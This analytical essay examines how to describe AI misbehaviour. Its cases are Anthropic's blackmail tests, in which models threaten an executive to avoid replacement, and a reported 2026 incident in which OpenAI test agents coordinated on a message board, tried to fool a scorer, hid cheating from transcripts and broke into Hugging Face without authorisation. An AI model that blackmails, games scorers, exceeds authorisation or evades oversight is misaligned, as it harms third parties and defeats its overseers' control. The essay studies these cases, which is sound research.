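The 84 per cent figure comes from the earlier version in the system card, and the last row comes from a separate scenario about corporate espionage. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) sums up the pattern as harmful behaviour after a threat to the model, a goal conflict, or both. The leaks are evidence against the view that the models cared only about survival, and the 84 per cent is evidence against the view that they cared only about their assigned goal.

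The story version fits every row, but it would fit any other result too. A language model always continues its text, so "it continued the scene" would have been just as true if Alex had written Kyle a polite farewell. A testable restatement has to predict which continuation is likely and explain why. For example, the training text contains a lot of fiction about AI systems that fight back when people try to switch them off, so one hypothesis is that a scene resembling this fiction makes a threat likely. If giving the model different stories did not change the blackmail rate, that would count against this hypothesis.

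DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4 produced blackmail at different rates when given the same emails, so even this version has to describe both the scene and how each company trained its model.

### Runs in which the model called the scene real

In another variation, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. Blackmail occurred in 55.1 per cent of runs where the reasoning text described the situation as real, and in 6.5 per cent of runs where the text described it as a test.

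Sceptics often reply that the model recognised a piece of fiction and played along. If so, blackmail should have been more common in the runs where the model called the scene a test, but it was less than one-eighth as common. The prediction from "it was only playing along" failed here, even though that description sounds more cautious than "it tried to save itself".

The difference doesn't establish that the model was protecting itself. A model with that aim might behave well in a test because it had nothing to protect, or because it expected somebody to be watching. But we would expect the same result from a program that continues text, since a passage that begins "this is a test of my ethics" usually goes on to describe good behaviour.

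Anthropic also did not assign the statements to runs at random, so whatever led the model to write "this is a test" may also have led it to write a harmless email. jeybird248, in *Literature Review*, concludes that misbehaviour increases when models believe a scenario is real. This goes beyond the evidence, which comes from one model and shows only what it wrote about the scenario. An experimenter could test the claim by choosing which statement the model continues from.

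### What the chimpanzees were signing

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think their field is repeating an old mistake. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system is said to pursue unwanted goals secretly, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson, who raised a gorilla called Koko, announced in 1978 that language was no longer exclusive to humans.

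Washoe may have signed "water bird" as a new name for a swan, or she may have signed "water" because she saw water and "bird" because she saw a bird. Or she may have produced many pairs of signs, and the researchers remembered the good one. An anecdote can't distinguish these possibilities, but a record of everything she signed might.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, kept such a record for his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He had hoped to show that Nim could make sentences. The videos showed trainers unconsciously prompting him, and his signs fitted the simpler description that he kept signing for things he liked until somebody gave him one. In his longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim repeatedly asked for an orange.

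The same method had exposed Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. "Hans calculates" and "Hans taps until the questioner moves" predict the same taps as long as the questioner knows the answer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans nearly always got them wrong.

Summerfield and colleagues criticize the AI research for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing its results in mental terms that the evidence doesn't support. One anecdote they cite is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him about being blind. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated the browser.

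The complaint about anecdotes applies less to the blackmail study, which counted outcomes over many runs. It also had a control, the scene with the affair but no threat or conflict, but it lacked a harmless scene with the same structure. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavered as much as it does in scenes about shutdown, mixed instructions would explain the wavering without any need to assume a wish to survive.

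They also object to the blackmail study's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They argue that an actor can play a gangster without being willing to hurt anyone, and that his performance doesn't predict how he behaves at home.

Researchers who test models this way have some good replies. One clear violation is enough to refute the claim that a model always follows its developer's rules. Controls matter more for claims about how often the model breaks the rules, or why. Mental words are also hard to avoid in some definitions. Deceiving someone means giving them a belief you think is false, so a test for deception has to look for something that functions as the deceiver's own belief. Summerfield and colleagues accept this, and ask researchers to show that the model holds an accurate version of the facts before they call its behavior deception.

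Comparing a model to an actor can also support mental language. If a model plays characters, it makes sense to describe a character's goals, and the most important character is the assistant that millions of people talk to. An actor stops playing a role when the play ends, but a company may run its assistant all day, with access to real email.

### Morgan's canon and the opposite mistake

Summerfield and colleagues recommend a principle of parsimony, that behaviour should not be explained by complex thought when something simpler would do. The best-known version in animal research is Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan stated in 1894. He held that researchers must not credit an animal's action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for it.

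Morgan's dog Tony could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn. Tony used to push his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to lift the latch. Over the following weeks he got better at it. This history explains the skill without assuming that Tony understood latches, which a visitor might have concluded from seeing him open the gate. It also suggests a test, because a dog with only this habit should not know how to open a gate whose latch has to be pushed down.

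The simpler explanation may still be false under this rule. Morgan later added that the rule allows a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has one. The opposite mistake is to refuse in advance to see human-like traits in animals that may have them, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". A person who makes this mistake about AI will find a way to redescribe any result, so no experiment can count against the redescription and it is no longer a hypothesis.

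It is also hard to say which explanation of the blackmail is simpler. Morgan could rank a habit below understanding because many animals that form habits show no sign of understanding anything. For a language model, "it continued a story" describes a complicated process. To continue a story about a cornered assistant convincingly, a program has to keep track of what the assistant is trying to achieve, what Kyle is afraid of, and which threat would work. The part of the explanation about the machine therefore still involves some of the goals and fears that the phrase seemed to remove.

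### Taking the motive out of the reasoning

If a model wrote the threat because it wanted to survive, removing that wish from its reasoning should make the threat rarer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* with four models that write out a chain of thought. From each model, they collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail. They cut each chain just before a given sentence and had the model write the rest again, 100 times per sentence. They measured the effect of a sentence's content by comparing the outcomes with those of rewritten chains in which nothing similar appeared later.

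They sorted the outcomes into six kinds, from explicit blackmail to accepting the replacement, and measured how much the mix changed:

*D* = Σ *p*(*a*) ln(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*))

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of runs with outcome *a* when the content is removed, and *q*(*a*) is the share when it is present. If removing the content doesn't change these shares, *D* is 0.

For sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", *D* was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With two outcomes that were equally likely at first, a *D* of 0.002 would correspond to a shift of about three percentage points. These sentences were also the easiest to remove. Sentences that set out the plan, such as one proposing an email to Kyle about his affair, were more likely to reappear after being removed, and their absence had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest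 that the talk of survival was mostly a justification added to a decision that came from noticing the leverage and forming a plan.

This is evidence against treating such a sentence as the model's motive, but it doesn't rule out a motive outside the text. A plan to stop the replacement is directed at an outcome even if the text doesn't say that survival is important, and the model's activations could represent that outcome even if no sentence mentions it.

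Macar and colleagues also found a weakness in tests, like those by Tamera Lanham's team, in which researchers edit a model's written reasoning by hand. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point changed it much more, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. So when an experimenter's edit has little effect on a model's output, the reason may be that the edit doesn't fit the surrounding text.

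Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) looked for causes in the model's activations. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of activations typical of each. They then ran blackmail scenes on an early version of the model, which produced blackmail 22 per cent of the time. The pattern for "desperate" was active while the model processed Kyle's frantic emails about his affair, and again while it wrote Alex's reasoning about how little time was left. When the researchers added this pattern to the activations, blackmail became more common. When they added the pattern for "calm", it became rarer.

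A moderate amount of the "angry" pattern also raised the rate. With a large amount, the model's output revealed the affair to the whole company, leaving Alex with nothing to threaten Kyle with. A system calculating how to survive would have kept the secret, but a furious character in a story might well reveal it.

Anthropic concludes that people who refuse all human terms are likely to miss behaviour that the terms would have led them to expect. The experiment supports this for "desperate". An engineer who knew the pattern only by a number would have had no reason to guess that adding it would produce more blackmail. Anthropic also says that the result doesn't show whether the model feels anything. The same pattern responded to Kyle's desperation and to Alex's, so the model seems to use it for whichever character the text is about.

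### Where the threats came from

Anthropic published its own explanation in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible sources. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded such acts when training the model in good behaviour, or training for other abilities might have produced them as a side effect. The third possibility was that the training in good behaviour had a gap, where the model's behaviour still reflected its original training text. They think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and Anthropic had then sold the model as an agent.

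On this account, Claude "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story" and produces what an AI in such a story would do. Although "views" is a mental verb, the explanation makes predictions that can be tested. If Anthropic's training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, an AI with another name should behave worse. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 did behave worse under other names, though it still behaved badly quite often when it was called Claude. If the model had simply been protecting itself, there is no obvious reason why a different name should have made it do so more.

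The explanation also predicts that training on better stories should reduce blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on fiction about AI systems that behave well. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

Other results don't fit the idea that the model just matches a scene to the nearest example. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenes much like the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. Across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much text.

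Kutasov and colleagues got the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the text, using chats in which a user asks for advice about a moral problem of her own. No AI in these chats is in danger, and nobody has a secret that an AI could use. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote the advice to fit its principles, the rate was 19 per cent, so the content of the advice mattered. What the model learnt from these chats carried over to an unfamiliar office scenario.

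The case against the other two sources is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can't have been the cause, because the model's behaviour kept improving while they applied it. But the runs they describe used exercises meant to make the model harmless, so they provide little evidence about whether training in, for example, programming had made its behaviour worse.

"The model resorted to blackmail" can now be restated in a form that has survived some tests. Anthropic trained Claude on human writing, including stories about machines that resist being switched off, and then on good behaviour, almost entirely in chats. Researchers wrote a scene with a threat, a secret and few other options. The model produced the next steps of an assistant in that position, including a threat, and did so using internal patterns that represented the character's state. This restatement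 includes a choice that the headlines left out, the lack of training for work with tools. It also predicts the effects of the name and the stories. It attributes the goal to a character and leaves open whether anything else in the system has one.

The Next Web (2026) remarks that the harm is the same even if the AI was only playing a part. If the company and its email system had been real, Kyle would have received the threat.

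### A score of zero

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence that its behavior changed generally, because Anthropic had trained it on scenes built like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar training and scored close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training scenes.

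Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on such scenes, so its score of zero is stronger evidence. But people had written a lot about the blackmail test by then, and a model trained on some of that writing might produce good behaviour because the scene was familiar. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose original training finished before Anthropic published the study. For later models, the best check is a scene that nobody has written about. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched new simulated workplaces for other kinds of misconduct and found some in models from several companies, though a search designed to find failures can't show how common they are.

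## "The agents went rogue": the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents copied real private data, unlike in the blackmail tests, which took place in a fictional office. In an early report collected by the computer scientist Cal Newport, The Hill wrote that some of OpenAI's agents "went rogue". Critics replied that people at OpenAI had run a badly guarded test. Outside investigators could check both descriptions against far more evidence than usual, because OpenAI had kept the agents' messages and much of the text they generated while working.

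### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, published an independent report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

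The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI began starting tens of thousands of agents on 7 July and meant to keep them apart. The next evening, an agent whose specified flaw could not reveal its flag found it could leave text where other agents would see it, and asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

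The agents soon worked out how to produce any task's flag without using the specified flaw. But they wrote in their messages that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its flag. Hundreds of them then worked on ways to make a cheat look legitimate.

The attack grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent posted Hugging Face login details that it had found exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 took part. Many were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would show how the scorer worked.

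In July, Fortune (2026) had given a different motive, reporting that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass and might not have considered this cheating. The transcripts contradict the second part of that account. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The claim that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking was wrong about what the transcripts would contain, although it sounded cautious.

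The evidence that the agents were mainly after the scorer is weaker. Wijk and colleagues used an AI program to label the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so at least 86 had both labels. It listed the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The investigators didn't check these labels closely, and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

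The program was GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on it, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. An AI analyst that does this may make the agents look more purposeful or better organised than they were.

### Civilisations, dogs and children

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel turned the reports into an essay called "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* describes it as an epic drama about three successive civilisations of bots. Patel compares the agent that started the message board to Philip of Macedon, and the agent that took over its work to Alexander. Vivek Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, objects to phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed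 themselves", and would rather read something like an air-crash report.

The agents themselves used Patel's word "sacrifice." Some experiments on the scorer were likely to end the run of the agent that tried them, and the results would help only the other agents. When others urged an agent with a large remaining budget to run such an experiment, it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By that estimate the agent was giving up almost nothing, but the estimate was probably wrong, since the investigators believe the agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already seen.

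A plain restatement is that the model received messages from other agents requesting a risky experiment and produced the commands for it. This leaves out the courage and loyalty that "sacrifice" suggests, which no evidence supports. But it also leaves out the exchange of one agent's chance of a pass for information useful to others, and there is plenty of evidence for that. A crash report would have to include the exchange because it kept the agents' research going.

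Other critics objected to "rogue". Eryk Salvaggio, an artist who writes about AI, titled his essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran an article blaming the Hugging Face breach on human decisions rather than rogue AI. One expert told Live Science that OpenAI had in effect asked a dog to fetch a ball and left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and nobody would call it rogue.

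In *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), Anika Collier Navaroli makes a similar comparison. She recalls a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by remembering how the passwords had worked on an earlier holiday. She describes the relative as a child with "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation", not as someone who had escaped containment.

Both comparisons remove the suggestion of rebellion, and the one with the gate adds a careless owner. But neither supports the claim that the agents had no goals, because dogs want balls and Navaroli explains the child's success partly by motivation.

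Navaroli was answering a question about guidance that the Associated Press gave journalists in September. As she quotes it, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want, or understand." The AP advises writers to explain what a system does and how well, who built it, and whom it could affect. A reporter can follow this advice without accepting the quoted sentence, which is a claim about minds that a news agency can't settle. Under that advice, the story would name OpenAI as the model's builder, but in this case readers also need to know who set the test, who was supposed to watch it, and who let it restart after an earlier problem.

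OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that its models, "operating under reduced safeguards", got around the controls meant to isolate them. This sentence has the models as its subject and leaves out who reduced the safeguards.

### What people at OpenAI did

There is less independent evidence about the people than about the agents. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigators give 26 June as the formal start date but say they concentrated on that week. OpenAI also excluded from the investigation how the behaviour arose in training and whether its safeguards worked. Most of what is known about its staff's decisions therefore comes from OpenAI.

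Some of the trouble began with the tasks. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's targets are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. OpenAI set these impossible tasks unintentionally, and gave some agents enough computing budget to keep trying for days. Under the instructions, using anything other than the specified flaw counted as failure, although the scoring apparently didn't check for this. If the instructions had offered credit for reporting that a task was impossible, fewer agents might have looked for a way to cheat.

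OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with cyberattacks. Testers often need to do this to find out what a model can do, but it makes isolation more important. The agents left their messages on an internal service they shared.

There had been warnings. CyberScoop reports that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, more than two months earlier. On 26 June some gained administrator access to the shared service, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. Staff investigated, paused some tests, dealt with the weakness that had given agents that access, and moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were writing to one another on the new copy, so staff had evidently not removed the agents'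 ability to leave messages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's report as an admission that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. These failings differ because people who never saw the messages from May needed better monitoring, while anyone who saw them and let the tests continue made a decision.

The monitoring was poor as well. According to a heading in the technical report, the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is true, the company already had suitable monitoring and was not using it where it ran its riskiest tests. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

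The agents also had no obvious way to raise the alarm. One that considered warning Hugging Face wrote, "We can notify? No user." If OpenAI had included a reporting address in the instructions, the agents might not have used it, but they would have had an alternative to the message board.

People outside OpenAI contributed too. Somebody had left Hugging Face login details exposed online, and Hugging Face's systems had weaknesses the agents could use. Most of the activity ended early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them unexpectedly, so luck may have limited the damage. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

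A writer can use these facts to restate "the agents went rogue". OpenAI set thousands of agents a test that many of them could not pass as instructed. It reduced their safeguards, gave them a service they could communicate through, and restarted the test without adequate monitoring after an earlier warning. The models then generated plans and commands, passed them to one another and used them to enter Hugging Face, largely to learn about a check they had read about. A writer should add that the models' own text often described the attack as outside the task. The word "rogue" conveys this, and it would be lost if the restatement called the whole affair a misconfigured test.

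### Whether talk of goals predicted it

Someone who knew only what OpenAI's staff had done could have predicted that agents would escape from the test, but perhaps not that they would appoint coordinators, hold votes of a kind and recruit one another for risky experiments. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that people who think of AI agents as roughly human-like would have been less surprised. He says they can explain the persuasion, the work for the group's benefit, the hierarchy and the occasional refusals together, while people who think of the agents as ordinary programs need a new theory for each.

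He adds that describing agents this way doesn't require claiming that they are conscious. But his argument is easier to make after the event, and the cooperation has at least one other explanation. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some situations. Anyone who knew that could have predicted teamwork from the design. The investigators couldn't pursue this because training was outside their scope.

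Goedecke also argues that anyone who expects a "stochastic parrot" trained on human text to act like a human already agrees with him. That makes his position hard to refute, since one can make the same predictions from training data alone, and the disagreement is then about which description is more convenient.

The agents' behaviour also differed from what one would expect of people. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent joined in. None seems to have tried to tell a human about it, and the investigators' searches found only three to six that considered doing so. Suppose 1,200 people each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting the attack. The chance that none would report it is 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about six in a million. The comparison is rough, because people in a group influence one another and these agents had no easy way to report. But about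 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one model, and anyone who knew that would have expected them to behave much more uniformly than a crowd of people.

A narrower defence of describing the agents as having goals doesn't depend on comparing them with people. The description summarises their behaviour if "they were trying to get past the scorer" accounts for thousands of messages on different subjects. It also implies that the agents would have stopped if they had learned the truth about the scorer, which people can test. Similarly, someone bailing out a boat to keep it afloat will stop if she learns that it is sitting on a sandbank, but someone who enjoys throwing water may carry on.

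Nobody has tested this prediction by telling the agents the truth about the scoring, but there is a little evidence for it. The agent that took over coordination of the message board hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets. It seems to have lost interest in the attack after other agents looked for a connection and found none. But the labels for the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour include a broader interest in credentials and shared infrastructure (66 agents) and opportunistic exploration (44). Some of those agents might have continued after learning that the flags were good enough. An experimenter could rerun the test with one added sentence about the scoring and count how many agents continue.

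Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, writes that he often uses Dennett's intentional stance and that asking what a model is trying to do can be useful. He wants people to use the design stance as well, because it shows where the "trying" came from. He objects to those in the industry who treat the intentional stance as the only worthwhile explanation. He thinks this moves accountability from the companies to the machine. He also criticises people who use only the design stance and treat a language model as completely predictable.

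The attack supports Salvaggio's case for explaining agents by both their design and their goals. The agents could reach one another, and nobody stopped them, because of what OpenAI's staff built and left unguarded. Their goal of passing the test explains why they then spent days investigating a scorer. But Salvaggio exaggerates when he writes that the industry rejects the design stance outright. OpenAI's technical report includes a plan to change network protections, monitoring and training, which are all design decisions.

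### A check that did not exist

OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts, as far as Wijk and colleagues could establish. An agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag that it and the others had worked out. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to use deception to pass a transcript check that didn't exist.

This is a difficult case for anyone who wants to describe machines without mentioning beliefs. The philosopher Franz Brentano argued in 1874 that mental states are directed at objects, and that these objects need not exist. A child can fear a ghost, for example, even though there are no ghosts. In the 1950s the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned this into a claim about sentences. "The agents broke into Hugging Face" can be true only if Hugging Face exists, but "The agents tried to fool a transcript check" can be true even if there is no check, just as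 "Diogenes looked for an honest man" can be true even if there are no honest men. Chisholm held that we need sentences of the second kind to describe thought, but never to describe purely physical events.

A check that doesn't exist can't cause anything. If the agents' actions were related to the check, the cause must have been something that represented it, which is usually called a belief. A log of commands would not explain why the agents avoided the easiest way to pass.

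The writer Venkatesh Rao develops a rival restatement in an essay that he labels as AI-assisted. A language model's output can become part of its later input, and on a shared board it can become part of other models' input too. The models read about scoring in the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they read in OpenAI's instructions that other methods would fail. They then generated text about a scorer that examines transcripts, and this text shaped what they and other agents produced next. Everything in this account exists, since the transcript check appears only as something described in text, and text can describe things that don't exist.

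Text on the board could change what agents did. Rao takes an example from OpenAI's report, in which an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although nothing else had changed.

However, "text about a scorer shaped later output" is much too loose to predict what the agents did. It would also fit an agent that wrote an essay about scorers. The agents tried to stage captures that looked legitimate, looked for ways to alter their records, and valued those among them that had never seen their flags. To predict this, a reader has to treat the text as a claim about the world and ask what would help an agent pass if the claim were true. People use the same reasoning to predict what someone with a certain belief and goal will do. Chisholm made a related objection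 to psychologists who hoped to define beliefs by behaviour. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes umbrellas keep the rain off.

The belief account also has trouble explaining why the agents put much effort into disguising the commands in their transcripts but little into disguising their chains of thought, where they discussed cheating openly. A student who thought an examiner would read all her notes would not write her plans for cheating in them. One chain of thought included the question, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The account can explain the behaviour if the other agents assumed the same, but only by adding a second belief to protect the first.

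Rao proposes changing the text an agent generates while keeping other conditions roughly the same. If replacing it with "working on it" makes no difference to later actions, the text wasn't affecting them. This would show whether the text mattered, but not whether "belief" is a good word for what it did. A closer test would be to rewrite every mention of the scorer in different words or in another language. If the agents did the same things, the cause would be the text's meaning, not its wording. An experimenter could also leave the text alone and suppress the activations that represent a transcript check, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit". If the agent then simply submitted its flag, there would be a state inside the model that "belief" could refer to.

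Nobody is likely to run such an experiment soon on the model that carried out most of the attack. OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers did not have access to it.

Another test is Murray Shanahan's requirement that a believer be able to check a belief against the world and revise it. The agents did try to check. Some left programs that would report to the board when the scorer ran, and one of these revealed the start of the command OpenAI used to run the scorer. A simple chatbot can't do that much, but the agents didn't discover their mistake during the week the investigators studied.

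So it is reasonable to write "the agents believed that the scorer read transcripts" if the writer also explains where the idea came from. The longer version, about text and its effects, is just as accurate and gives more information about the people who wrote the instructions. Neither version shows that the agents had experiences. Chisholm's argument is about which words a description needs. The philosopher W. V. Quine agreed that sentences about belief can't be translated into physical terms, and concluded that science should do without them.

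### Who gave the agents their goals

Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, told Live Science, "Models don't have intent; humans have the intent." The philosopher Maarten Boudry similarly describes the goals of such systems as "myopic, pre-programmed objectives" that involve no stake in the system's survival.

OpenAI's staff assigned the agents the goal of retrieving a flag through a specified flaw. They didn't ask anyone to study the scorer, falsify records or attack another company, and the instructions ruled out other ways of capturing the flag. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Many of the agents' immediate tasks came from other agents. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

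If "human-assigned" only means that the agents' tendencies came from training that people designed, it is probably true but doesn't show that the agents were doing what anybody wanted. *The Hugging Face Incident*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what it was told, since OpenAI had told it to solve the problem and presumably hadn't mentioned other companies. Alexander still thinks that people who use this to deny that a misaligned AI went rogue are missing the point.

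The available evidence supports Boudry's claim about survival. Agents that agreed to experiments likely to end their own runs don't seem to put much value on continuing, although some hesitated or asked for a delay. "Myopic" is less accurate, because the agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and the projects went on for days. "Pre-programmed" suggests that somebody wrote down the objective beforehand, but nobody did so for the attack on Hugging Face.

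The refusals complicate the claim further. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the attack to be malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using credentials it had no right to, but held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. An agent vetoed this, saying it would mean manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed the email seems to be the one that had found the Hugging Face login details.

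Instructions alone don't easily explain why agents set the same kind of task behaved so differently, but a refusal doesn't show that an agent had chosen its own values. Companies train models to avoid malicious activity, so the agent that stayed out may have been closer to what OpenAI intended than the hundreds that took part. The difference could have come from what each agent had already read, or from chance in how the program picked its next words. The investigators describe too few refusals to tell what caused it.

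None of this affects whether OpenAI is responsible. Goedecke points out that if overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, people would still blame the company, without needing to prove that the interns had no goals of their own. Critics can therefore blame OpenAI without claiming that its staff assigned every goal the agents pursued.

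## When a description in terms of goals predicts more than one without

Asking what goals the agents that attacked Hugging Face had would have helped someone predict their next move, but the same question doesn't help anyone predict a calculator's output. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference, and since 2018 several groups of researchers have tried to measure it.

### A stockbroker seen from Mars

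The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts behavior by attributing beliefs and goals. Suppose some Martians are so good at physics that they can predict every particle on Wall Street, and so know the closing share prices days in advance. They can predict a stockbroker without attributing beliefs or goals, as an engineer can predict a thermostat. If having beliefs is only a matter of being easier to predict when beliefs are attributed, then people seem to have beliefs from one another's point of view but not from the Martians'.

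Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, replied that these Martians would miss a real pattern even if they predicted every movement. They could predict how a broker's fingers and vocal cords will move when he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have dialled with another finger or used other words, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have carried on in the same way. The Martians would not see that in each case somebody ordered 500 shares.

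The Martians could still work out each alternative separately, so they could predict every individual event. But they lack a short statement that covers all the alternatives. People can't do the Martians' calculation, so the statement does let them predict more.

Predicting from goals also takes much less information. In another of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. A Martian who predicts from physics alone has to calculate what happens at every junction on the way. If the police close a road, the eavesdropper's prediction will probably still be right, because the husband will drive another way.

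*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) moved the argument to John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell turns on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough pattern of cells can carry out any computation, so a pattern of something like ten trillion cells could play chess. A person who applied the rule to every cell would predict the pattern perfectly but would have to work through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Someone who knew the pattern was playing chess could look for White's best move and usually be right. She would be wrong if the program played badly, or if stray cells drifted in and broke the machine.

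### Whether a useful pattern is a real one

One can accept all this and still object that usefulness doesn't make goals real, since a description may be useful to people with limited brains without being true of the thing it describes.

Dennett argues that people are free to choose the intentional stance, but they don't control whether it works. Astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but nobody gets rich by betting on them. He defines a pattern precisely using a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots mostly form bars, a shorter message can describe the bars ("ten black, ten white, and so on") and list the exceptions. The picture has a pattern if any description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has found that description.

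He also has to explain why this doesn't attribute goals to everything. A lectern could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit. Explaining the blackmail emails by saying "it continued the story" had the same fault, because that explanation would have fitted whatever the model wrote.

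The reply establishes less than some people want. Dennett accepts that two observers can find different patterns in the same person. They may bet differently on what she will do, even on whether she will kill herself, and both come out ahead over the years. He thinks there may then be no further fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. He also distinguishes the pattern in a person's behaviour from any matching pattern in her brain. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain pattern exists too. Researchers found a matching inner state when Claude rhymed "rabbit" with "grab it", but predicting behaviour successfully doesn't guarantee that they will find one in other cases.

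### Agents and devices

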